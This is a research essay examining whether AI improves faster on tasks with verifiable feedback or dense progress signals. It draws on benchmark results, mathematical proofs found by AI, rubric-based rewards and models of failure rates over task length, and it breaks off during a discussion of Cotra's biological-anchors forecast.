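The same account also has a more favourable result, that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is probably something like basic competence, since a design can apparently be above it and still not be useful. A junior researcher, for example, might well produce a sound evaluation that nobody needs. On that reading the two results are compatible, and models improved noticeably in a year at a task with no automatic check, though not enough to be useful in practice.

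The philosophy task is a less clear case of poor feedback than it first appears. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Once people have rated the arguments, a program can instantly compare a model's scores with theirs. But collecting enough good human ratings to train on is expensive, and the ratings may be noisy. The main problems therefore seem to be the cost and fidelity of feedback. Evaluation design has the further problem that each new design needs a new expert judgement.

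METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. This is partly unavoidable, because there will be few data points if each one needs a specialist's opinion. Forecasters will then know least about progress on the tasks where the hypothesis predicts it will be slow.

### Two benchmarks that moved quickly

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, each with a definite answer that a program can check. The best score on its hardest tier, Tier 4, was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier in September 2026.

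The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for. People judge whether an agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

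The success rate on the second benchmark rose about seventeenfold in 13 months, even though its projects have no answer key and a person makes the final judgment of whether the work is good enough. This is evidence against a strong form of the hypothesis, that AI hardly improves at a task unless a machine can check the results.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that freelance work contains many smaller tasks that can be checked. For example, an agent can test whether a file opens, or look at a drawing it has made and see that a wall is missing. This is plausible, and would mean that the projects have better signals along the way than at the end. But if any task with some checkable parts counts as having good feedback, the hypothesis predicts slow progress on very few tasks. Developers may also have found substitutes for an automatic checker, or skills learned elsewhere may have carried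 over.

The gap between the two benchmarks depends entirely on how improvement is calculated, so a direct comparison doesn't establish that verifiable tasks improve more than twice as fast.

| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| First score | About 5% | 2.5% |
| Latest score | 97.6% | 41.3% |
| Months between them | 14 | 13 |
| Percentage points gained | 93 | 39 |
| Success rate multiplied by | 20 | 17 |
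| Failure rate divided by | 40 | 1.7 |
| Odds of success multiplied by | 770 | 27 |

FrontierMath is ahead in every row, but its lead is small by success rate and large by failure rate. No row is the correct one, because a percentage depends on how many easy and hard items the designers included. If half the freelance projects had been simple logos, the index might have started at 30% and risen more slowly. The newsletter Understanding AI makes the general point with two sets of exam questions. Humanity's Last Exam is harder than the older MMLU, but there's no obvious way to say how much harder.

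Comparing one model's scores on both tests at least rules out differences between models. GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed FrontierMath Tier 4, scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's table. Few freelancers could solve any of the mathematics problems, while professionals can by definition do the freelance projects. The verifiability hypothesis predicts this reversal of the human order of difficulty, but so do other explanations, such as the effort developers put into mathematics, or the fact that a mathematics problem is fully stated on one page while a client's wishes often aren't.

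FrontierMath is harder to reconcile with forecasts based on signal *density*. The grader checks only the final answer, so if intermediate signals are what matter, AI should have mastered these problems late. But AI went from solving almost none of them to almost all in 14 months.

One way to defend density as a predictor is to count the signals that a model produces for itself. A mathematician can test a conjectured formula on small cases, and a model that can run programs can do the same thousands of times. A failed case is a signal even though no grader supplied it. If these signals count, research mathematics has much denser feedback than its scoring alone provides. But someone would then have to decide which of them count before looking at the results, and nobody did this for FrontierMath.

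### Where progress sped up

If feedback matters mainly through reinforcement learning, progress should have accelerated once developers began using much more of it, especially where rewards are easy to construct. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the first prediction by fitting eight kinds of growth curve to four measures of AI ability and checking how well each curve predicted later results.

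Progress had sped up on three measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a general index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Two separate straight lines usually fit the data best, one for ordinary language models and another for "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. They arrived in 2024, around the time developers were increasing both reinforcement learning and the computation models use per answer, so the timing can't separate their effects.

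The report cautions that these three measures are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted and where programs can check the answers. Progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have accelerated. That is a reasonable guess, but none of the four measures consists of such tasks, so the analysis cannot test it.

The measure that didn't accelerate was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Its solutions are easy to verify, since a program computes how accurate each one is. Unlike the other measures, though, it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. They therefore get much less feedback than a software agent, which can normally run its code as many times as it needs to and read the error messages.

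This is close to the comparison that the hypothesis needs, because the work is similar and the final check is reliable, but there are fewer signals along the way. The result matches what the hypothesis predicts, but it is only suggestive evidence for signal density. Epoch AI offers a simpler explanation, that recent training hasn't focused on working under such tight restrictions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change of pace reliably.

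### Broad gains across ordinary jobs

Programming and mathematics are a small part of what people do at work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, covers a much wider range. The team had more than 40 language models do over 3,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, and collected over 17,000 ratings from people with experience of the job. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it, without edits, as at least minimally sufficient.

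Mertens and colleagues found that AI progress is mostly a "rising tide", in which AI gets gradually better at almost everything, rather than a "crashing wave", in which it goes quickly from failing at a small set of tasks to succeeding at nearly all of them. Leading models succeeded at tasks of three to four hours about half the time in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65% of the time in the third quarter of 2025.

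Most of these tasks can't be checked automatically, which is why the researchers needed so many raters. Steady improvement on them is further evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. It doesn't contradict a weaker form, in which AI improves faster on checkable tasks, because the study didn't compare the two kinds of task.

A doubling of the time horizon is a much smaller improvement in Mertens and colleagues' data than in METR's, though the pace of doubling looks similar. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the horizon, the length of task at which models reach a given success rate, doubles every 3.8 months. But length made little difference to success in their data. A task ten times as long lowered the chance of success only from 60% to about 52%, so a small improvement in quality lengthens the horizon a lot. Their formula implies that doubling the length of a task cuts a 50%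 chance of success to about 48%, which means that one doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about two percentage points. On METR's tasks, success falls much more sharply with length.

Average success varied between types of job, from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair. Without ratings of the feedback in each task, we can't tell whether feedback explains the difference. Repair work does seem to give clearer feedback, since it's easy to check whether a repaired boiler heats the water, while a badly drafted contract may cause no trouble for ten years. But the study covers only the parts of each job that involve text, and for a boiler engineer these may be closer to writing up the visit than to fixing the boiler.

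The method may also have hidden some real differences. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model would probably cut the time needed by at least 10%, which would tend to leave out the work that AI does worst. "Minimally sufficient" is also a low standard. For a one-hour task, the fitted curves give a success rate of about 63% at that standard and 28% for work of superior quality. If good feedback matters most for improving work from passable to excellent, the headline figures would miss most of its effect.

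### Behind, or falling further behind?

Tasks that are hard to verify could be on a lower curve in two senses. AI might improve at the same rate on them as on easily verified tasks but reach each level after a fixed delay, or it might improve more slowly on them, so that the delay grows. A forecaster needs to know which is true to estimate how long the delay will be.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did less well on real tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with benchmark-based estimates of the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes with 80% success. For matching models, the benchmark estimate was 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon on Google's.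 Naam's figures imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

If both kinds of task improved at METR's rate of one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of only about 20 months. Naam argues that the delay isn't fixed, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would suggest. However, his evidence covers only four months, which is a short time from which to infer a trend.

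The gap is too large to be explained by errors in human timing alone, but it reflects several things besides feedback. The people who timed METR's tasks didn't know the project, and a newcomer can take several times as long as an employee who wrote half the code. If the companies' figures rest on their own employees' times, a task METR rates at one hour is easier than one the companies rate at one hour. Naam also estimated the benchmark horizons from general capability scores, and discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Real assignments are also often vague, so a model can fail at them even when the finished work is easy to check.

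METR's original paper contains evidence for the fixed delay. METR rated its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which are ways that real work tends to be less tidy than a test. It chose factors that seemed typical of real tasks and relevant to how well AI agents perform, according to a passage quoted in *The length of horizons*. They include whether a task can easily be reset and whether it comes with a way to check the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved on both at similar rates. The evidence isn't a strong reply to Naam, because it covers models up to early 2025 and even the messiest tasks in the suite were fairly tidy.

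Redwood Research estimates that the horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. Together, the rough estimates put easily checked software first, METR's mixture next and everyday company work last, as verifiability predicts. But the three sets also run from self-contained to heavily dependent on context, so context alone would produce the same ranking.

### Has anyone measured density itself?

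Nobody seems to have counted the progress signals in a broad set of real tasks and compared the counts with when AI mastered each task. The forecasts and benchmark results are about verifiability, and usually only in the crude sense of whether a program can grade the finished work.

The LessWrong post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* is the nearest attempt. It looked for features that distinguish the tasks at which AI is unusually good, testing a preregistered list of candidates within METR's suite. Only one feature, whether a task needs only known approaches, had a significant effect in the expected direction, and that effect was barely significant on one of the measures used.

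This is a weak negative result. The author still believes that AI is much better at some kinds of task than others, and suspects that the suite is too uniform to show it, because it contains only software tasks that a program can grade. Similarly, a study of how height affects success at basketball might find very little effect if it included only professional players.

*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that human completion time probably doesn't fully explain how difficult a task is for AI, and that it is getting harder to measure as tasks grow longer. It recommends that forecasters track several attributes, especially the combined cost of the human and AI work needed to finish a task. Signal density would be a natural attribute to add if two people rating the same task could agree on it.

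The evidence so far shows a moderately strong association between verifiability and early mastery. It fits AI's early success in mathematics and programming, the reversal of the human order of difficulty in GPT-6 Astra's scores, and the weak results on evaluation design. But scores on freelance work rose so fast that the association isn't strict enough to conclude that AI will stay poor at tasks without a checker. The two most relevant cases conflict on whether the density of progress signals matters. Progress didn't accelerate on WeirdML, which restricts these signals, but AI nearly finished FrontierMath's hardest tier even though the benchmark gives no credit before the final answer.

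## What can replace missing progress signals?

Some abilities appeared early even though nobody rewarded models for them. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was only pretrained. OpenAI asked people whether a person or the model had written a short news article, and their answers were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-3 could also translate French into English, although its developers hadn't trained it for translation and about 93% of the words in its training text were English.

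There is no good automatic check for fluent prose or translation. Two skilled translators can translate a sentence differently and both be right. A forecaster who expected AI to start with tasks that are easy to score would not have predicted that it would learn to write fluently or translate when it did. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that computers would be relatively productive where "the criteria for success are quantifiable". Ege Erdil quotes this prediction in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) and points out that deep learning proved it wrong.

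GPT-3 got dense feedback on a different task, predicting the next token. Some web pages give a quotation followed by its translation, and a model can predict the translation better if it can translate the quotation. A model can therefore learn one skill from feedback on another, if people have written down enough examples. This works less well when the examples leave out the hard part. Mathematicians publish finished proofs but seldom their failed attempts, so a model can learn more from published proofs about what a proof looks like than about how to find one.

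### A better starting point

Pretraining also makes later reinforcement learning possible by raising the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a task has a pass-or-fail reward and each attempt costs ten cents. The last row of the table assumes 1,000 training updates with 768 attempts each.

| | Success rate of one in a billion | Success rate of one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed for one success | 1 billion | 100 |
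| Average cost of one success | $100 million | $10 |
| Groups of eight attempts with at least one success | 1 in 125 million | 1 in 13 |
| Expected successes in the whole training run | 0.0008 | 7,680 |

Training is hopeless in the first case and straightforward in the second, though the task gives no more signals than before. The improvement in the model can be fairly modest. If the task has 20 steps and every step must be right, a success rate of one in a billion corresponds to about 35% reliability per step, and one in a hundred corresponds to about 79%. (The tests of pretrained policies on the BRIDGE games found the same kind of effect, but theory predicted its size poorly.)

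Forecasters can miss large gains if they look only at benchmark scores. When a model's success rate on a task rises from one in a billion to one in 100,000, it needs on average one ten-thousandth as many attempts to produce a success it can learn from. But a benchmark with a few attempts per problem will almost certainly show a score of zero throughout.

### Signals that a system makes for itself

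A learner can turn a result at the end of a task into signals along the way by learning to predict that result. In the board game Go, the winner is decided only at the end, often after 200 moves or more. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) included a network that estimated each side's chance of winning from any position. If Black's estimated chance falls from 60% to 45% after Black moves, the move was probably a mistake, and the program can use this information immediately.

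AlphaGo Zero learned these estimates from games against itself. Self-play also solved the problem of never succeeding, because even two players who move at random produce a winner. Two equally strong players each win about half their games, which is when a win-or-lose result carries the most information. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, without having studied any human games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

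Learned estimates don't help a learner that has never succeeded, because it will predict failure from every position. Prakash and Buvanesh's step scores failed on the large star graph for the same reason. Self-play needs an opponent, which a chemist looking for a new catalyst doesn't have. A rough substitute is to have one copy of a model set problems that another copy can solve about half the time, but someone or something still has to check the answers.

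The tests that a programming agent writes for itself are only as good as its understanding of the job. If a client wants prices to include tax and the agent mistakenly assumes they exclude it, the program and its tests will contain the same mistake, so every test will pass.

### Turning expert judgement into a reward

For work that needs an expert's opinion, developers can write down the expert's criteria and have a language model apply them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a system that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite each question before the search.

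A binary reward gives 1 if the answer appears among the top results and 0 otherwise. The model made eight attempts at each question, and in 18.34% of these groups of attempts, all eight failed, so the model got no signal.

To grade the failures, experts scored about 100 rewrites and explained their scores. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria: whether the rewrite keeps the user's meaning, names the important people or things, adds specific terms, and is well formed. During training, another language model scored each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. There were 79,000 training questions with eight rewrites each, so a rubric based on about 100 expert judgements was enough to score more than 600,000 rewrites.

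| Method | Groups with any difference in reward | Answer in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Rewriting by a prompted model | – | 67.9% |
| Training with the binary reward | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Training with graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Training with graded search results and the rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The middle column comes from a separate measurement before training, which found that 93.5% of groups gave no signal under the binary reward, far more than the 18.34% in which every attempt failed. If the two measurements are comparable, all eight attempts succeeded in about three-quarters of the groups. The binary reward would then have been uninformative mainly because it was too easy to earn, whereas "sparse" usually describes a reward that is rarely earned.

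Bansal and colleagues conclude that density alone isn't enough, because training with graded search results did no better than leaving the question unrewritten. But graded search results account for four of the six points gained over the binary reward, and the rubric accounts for the other two. The graded reward also gave credit for keeping the question's own words, so the model may have learned mostly to copy the question.

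The method is meant for fields like finance, where nobody can check a result automatically. But the experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers, and every version of the reward checked for those answers. The experiment therefore shows that adding a rubric to an automatic check can improve on the check alone. It didn't test whether a rubric can replace the check, which is harder because a model trained on the rubric alone would have more to gain from exploiting its flaws.

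### How AI solved open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test case because its final check gives little guidance. The proof checker Lean only accepts or rejects a complete formal proof, so a mathematician can't use it to learn that an idea is 80% of the way to a theorem. But the check is very reliable. Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean proof had needed to be retracted by November 2026, while several without one had.

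AI solved several famous open problems in 2026. As with FrontierMath, this means either that progress signals within a task don't matter much or that the systems got some from a source other than the final check.

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for determining whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a separate model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

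The agents therefore had no verdict on the whole proof while they searched, but they had other guidance. OpenAI had also set them easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler solution. Groups of agents tried different approaches, and OpenAI used its programming agent Codex to collect their most useful ideas for new prompts.

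This is close to how an evolutionary algorithm works, with people and Codex doing the selection. Someone has to judge which unfinished ideas are promising, and no formal check can do that.

The agents could also build on a human method. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that develops infinite speed. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force in their solution wasn't smooth. Much of the method was therefore already known, as was the remaining step, which was to find a similar construction with a smooth force.

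Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using language models to develop the same human method for about a year. Scientific American reports that their progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they solved a version of the Euler problem. The human method was available throughout, so their sudden success may be due more to improved models than to improved signals. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted it after hearing of the pair's progress. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but that a rumour of a solution prompted the whole effort. Even a rumour can be a useful signal, because it gives searchers reason to think that a solution exists.

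#### VP ≠ VNP

Human methods seem to have helped less with VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, the permanent is also the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. VP ≠ VNP means that this isn't true of the permanent.

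Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme mathematicians had developed to attack a closely related question. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

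The problem does offer a graded score, however, because someone working on it can compare two failed attempts by the bounds they prove. For an n × n matrix, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). OpenAI's proof has the smaller exponent 5/4. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, which settles the question, although the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations. It is unclear whether the AI systems compared attempts this way, because Aaronson and Zhang describe the proofs but not the search for them. VP ≠ VNP is therefore the harder case for anyone who thinks that signals within the task are essential.

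#### The Riemann hypothesis

A natural graded score can also be a poor guide to progress. The Riemann hypothesis states that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, an infinite set of points, all lie on a single line. In August 2026, Claude failed to prove it but raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Despite this large increase, Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof.

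Another score is the proven limit on how far a zero can be from the line. Mathematicians had long known that the distance was less than 1/2, and by October AI had lowered the limit to 3/8. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved that the distance is always zero. Someone who had followed only these two scores would have had little reason to expect a full proof within weeks.

Claude also had an expert's guidance. According to a report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge worked repeatedly with Claude for months, whereas most of the large set of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. An expert who keeps choosing the most promising direction also provides a progress signal, though it is slow and takes a lot of the expert's time.

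OpenAI's October release suggests that such guidance is often unnecessary. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) counts 372 solved problems in the release. He also says the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have tried more than 3,700. It failed at over 90% of them even though all were in mathematics or theoretical computer science, where a good final check is possible at least in principle.

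#### Checked lemmas

Lean can give feedback during the work if someone divides a proof into lemmas, smaller theorems that lead to the main one. Anthropic used this approach to produce a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the original proof in 1995, so the task was to translate an existing proof rather than find a new one.

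Dozens of Claude agents proved 30,300 theorems in 11 days, or about one every 30 seconds, and 97% of them went into the final proof. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, from Anthropic, can therefore plot the agents' progress as a running total of theorems proved. But Lean's feedback alone wasn't enough. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a graph of theorem statements and their connections, so each agent could choose what to prove next from the graph.

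A lemma that passes Lean's check is certainly true, but it may be useless. The agents knew from the published proof which lemmas they needed, so almost every success brought them closer to finishing. Mathematicians looking for a new proof have no such plan, and could prove many true lemmas without getting any closer to it. Checking still keeps them from relying on a false one. Anthropic says Claude appears to use partial Lean proofs in this way when working on new results, much as it uses numerical simulations to test an idea.

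The case for signals in mathematics is reasonable but incomplete. Researchers and AI systems found easier problems, human methods and provable lemmas where the final check gave no guidance. But almost any famous problem has easier versions and a long history of partial results, so one could easily list such signals for the thousands of problems the AI didn't solve.

### Signals, data or money?

Even if AI does master tasks with good progress signals first, data and investment may be the real reasons. Programming has plenty of both. Mathematics has less commercial value, but it has a large literature and high prestige, and laboratories use it to show what their models can do.

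Erdil argues that forecasters should weigh several of these causes together. He thinks extrapolating from past progress works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't do at all, he recommends starting with the task's difficulty, judged by how much training data exists, how many resources it takes to obtain reward signals, and how much computation and learning the human brain needs for the task.

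Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ in a person's first 30 years. AI developers can already afford that much computation, and for most tasks they have at least as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. But they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution has probably improved the brain's algorithms most for perception and movement, so AI should reach human level first in tasks where it has a large advantage in data and human algorithms are relatively poor. Scientific reasoning is one of his examples.

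This would explain the early success in mathematics without reference to feedback. It also helps explain why language models learned to write essays before robots became reliable at housework. That order is awkward for the signal hypothesis, because a robot carrying a cup across a room can measure its distance from the table at every moment. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that real robots are slow and break things, so each signal is harder to obtain than it seems. Erdil also considers how hard signals are to obtain, but he gives no weights for the different causes, so his method can't rank two tasks if one has more data and the other has rewards that are easier to obtain.

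The most useful comparisons are between tasks where the explanations make different predictions. Company strategy is valuable and people have written a great deal about it, but it gives slow and unreliable feedback. Composing crosswords in Welsh has little commercial value and a small literature, but a program can check at every step whether the words fit. If AI masters many tasks like the crosswords before tasks like company strategy, money and data can't be the main reason. A few examples wouldn't be enough, because skills learned from English crosswords may transfer to Welsh ones.

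The thousands of problems behind OpenAI's October release could provide a cleaner test. OpenAI's AI attempted all of them, most have little direct commercial value, and the goal is nearly always a proof. Mathematicians who don't know the results could rate each problem on whether a computer can test small cases, whether easier versions exist, and whether a partial result has a meaningful score. They could also count the papers about each problem. If the AI solved a larger share of the problems with good signals than of other problems with as many papers, that would be good evidence that signals matter. The test would require a list of the problems the AI failed to solve as well as those it solved, and the amount of computation it used on each.

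Spending and signals are harder to separate in the wider economy because each can cause the other. Laboratories pay people to write rubrics and tests for valuable tasks, and they also spend more on a task once good signals make training effective. A study that holds spending constant would miss the second effect and so understate the importance of signals.

### How soon can someone build the signal?

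Since people can build progress signals, a forecaster who rates a task by the feedback it gives today may predict that models will master it later than they actually do. A better forecast adds the time until someone builds a good enough signal to the time a model then needs to learn from it. Pretraining can shorten the learning time or make the signal unnecessary.

The time needed to build a signal varies widely. Users of AlphaEvolve have taken anywhere from a few hours to many months to write an evaluator, while Bansal and colleagues started with about 100 graded examples. Building a signal is easier when experts can agree on which of two failed attempts is better, because they can then write their reasons into a rubric. Someone also needs a reason to pay for the work, so commercial value helps predict when a signal will exist.

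Confirming that a signal tracks success may take longer than building it. A cook can test a rubric for soup the same evening. A rubric for parenting advice is just as quick to write, but finding out whether high-scoring advice produces happier adults would take about 20 years. More computation won't shorten that wait, so a lack of good signals is most likely to hold AI back on tasks like this.

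## Are long tasks always short of feedback?

A long wait for the result, as with parenting advice, is only one reason why people call a task "long". Others are the hours of work it needs and the number of steps that depend on earlier steps. A task can be long in one of these ways and short in the others:

| Task | Human working time | Dependent steps | Wait for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking 2,000 spelling tests | Weeks | A few per test | None |
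| Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand | About an hour | Hundreds | Seconds, with a computer |
| Planting an oak for timber | Minutes | A few | About a century |

METR's time horizons measure tasks only by human working time, so they don't account for whether one mistake ruins the whole task. A teacher who misreads one of 2,000 spelling tests has still marked the other 1,999 correctly, but one wrong digit early in a long multiplication makes the final answer wrong.

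### Twenty steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, and a single failure ruins the result. If the only reward comes at the end, the learner needs about a million (2²⁰) attempts on average to succeed once. If it can check each step and repeat it until it works, it needs an average of two tries per step, or 40 in total.

| What the learner can do | Step attempts needed at 50% per step | At 95% per step |
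|---|---|---|
| See only the final result | 21 million | 56 |
| Check every step, but start again after a failure | 2.1 million | 36 |
| Check and save after every ten steps | 20,480 | 33 |
| Check and save after every five steps | 640 | 26 |
| Check and save after every step | 40 | 21 |

Most of the benefit comes from being able to resume after a failure. The second row improves little on the first because someone who learns of a failure immediately still has to start again, like a tightrope walker who falls.

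When each step succeeds 95% of the time, a 20-step run without checkpoints succeeds 36% of the time, and perfect checkpoints would reduce the work by less than two-thirds. More reliable steps can therefore replace checkpoints, but only up to a certain task length. With 200 steps at 95%, a run without checkpoints succeeds about once in 28,500 attempts, and raising its success rate to 36% would take about 99.5% reliability per step.

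*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that single-step tests make it easy to underestimate progress on long tasks. If a model's accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% per step, its score on a single-step test barely changes. But the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing rises from 69 steps to 693.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

If real tasks worked like this example, success would fall exponentially with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that such a curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own. On this account, an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long a person would take. If its 50% time horizon is T, its chance of completing a task of length t is

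success = 0.5^(t/T)

An agent that completes a day's work half the time would therefore complete two days' work a quarter of the time. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

The formula implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found a larger gap for models in general, with 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

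In February 2026, a reanalysis of METR's data changed Ord's mind. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, the failure rate fell as the task went on for every model in the analysis. The revised curve has one more number, k:

success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls. The estimates for AI models cluster around 0.6, while the estimate for humans is about 0.37. For a worker with a one-hour horizon, the curves give these success rates:

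| Task length | Constant failure rate | k = 0.6 (AI) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 79% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

People may do better on the longest tasks because they are better at repairing their mistakes. But the curve would have the same shape even without any repair if some tasks were easier per minute than others or some people were more skilled. Failures would then come mostly from the hard tasks and the weaker workers, so the remaining attempts would look less and less likely to fail.

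The shape of the curve matters most for work that needs high reliability. With a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, AI would then reach a given length at 99% reliability about two years after reaching it at 50%. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is less than 1/1,000 of the 50% horizon, and the delay would be nearly three and a half years. METR's own curve fits slightly better than Ord's revised one and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so nobody knows how long this delay is.

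### Can models recover from their own mistakes?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this more directly. It gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Larger models could keep going for many more steps, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. But accuracy per step fell as the run went on, partly because the text the model had to work from got longer. Models were also more likely to make a mistake when that text contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the model larger didn't reduce this second effect, but letting it reason before answering did.

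A model's tendency to make more mistakes after the first one matters when the first can be repaired, because the model becomes less reliable just when it needs to fix something. If the first mistake is fatal, later ones make no difference.

This seems to conflict with the falling failure rates in METR's data. The difference may be that METR's agents can run their code and see when something has broken. It may also be that METR's curve compares different tasks, while this experiment followed models through a single task.

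*LEAD* (2026) also found that accuracy falls quickly on long puzzles made of simple steps, and concluded that models can't reliably complete such tasks unless they are divided into parts. If each part starts with a clean context, the model also has fewer of its earlier mistakes in its input.

Agents that can recover from mistakes can complete much longer tasks. If 5% of steps fail, an agent that never repairs a failure has even odds of getting through about 14 steps. Repairing 90% of failures raises that to about 138 steps, and repairing 99% raises it to about 1,400. Redwood Research argues that each doubling of the time horizon should eventually become easier than the last, because an agent that repaired every mistake could work indefinitely.

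Its author had expected the horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times the horizon on METR's tasks, but later estimated 20 times. In two very large projects, the author's AI system did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. The code quality was low, and the system sometimes needed reminding to keep going. But its agents could keep testing and fixing the program, so they could usually recover from bad decisions.

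### Cotra's forecast

An influential forecast assumed that long tasks would need far more computation to learn. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", which would speed up economic growth about tenfold. For several of her scenarios, she used the formula

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters (adjustable weights). K × P^α is the number of data points it needs, estimated from how data requirements had grown with model size. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. Doubling the horizon length doubles the computation.

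One of her examples is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ operations per second and 3 billion parameters. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which she priced at $200 million. With a horizon of one second, training would cost about $60,000.

Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and considered three ranges:

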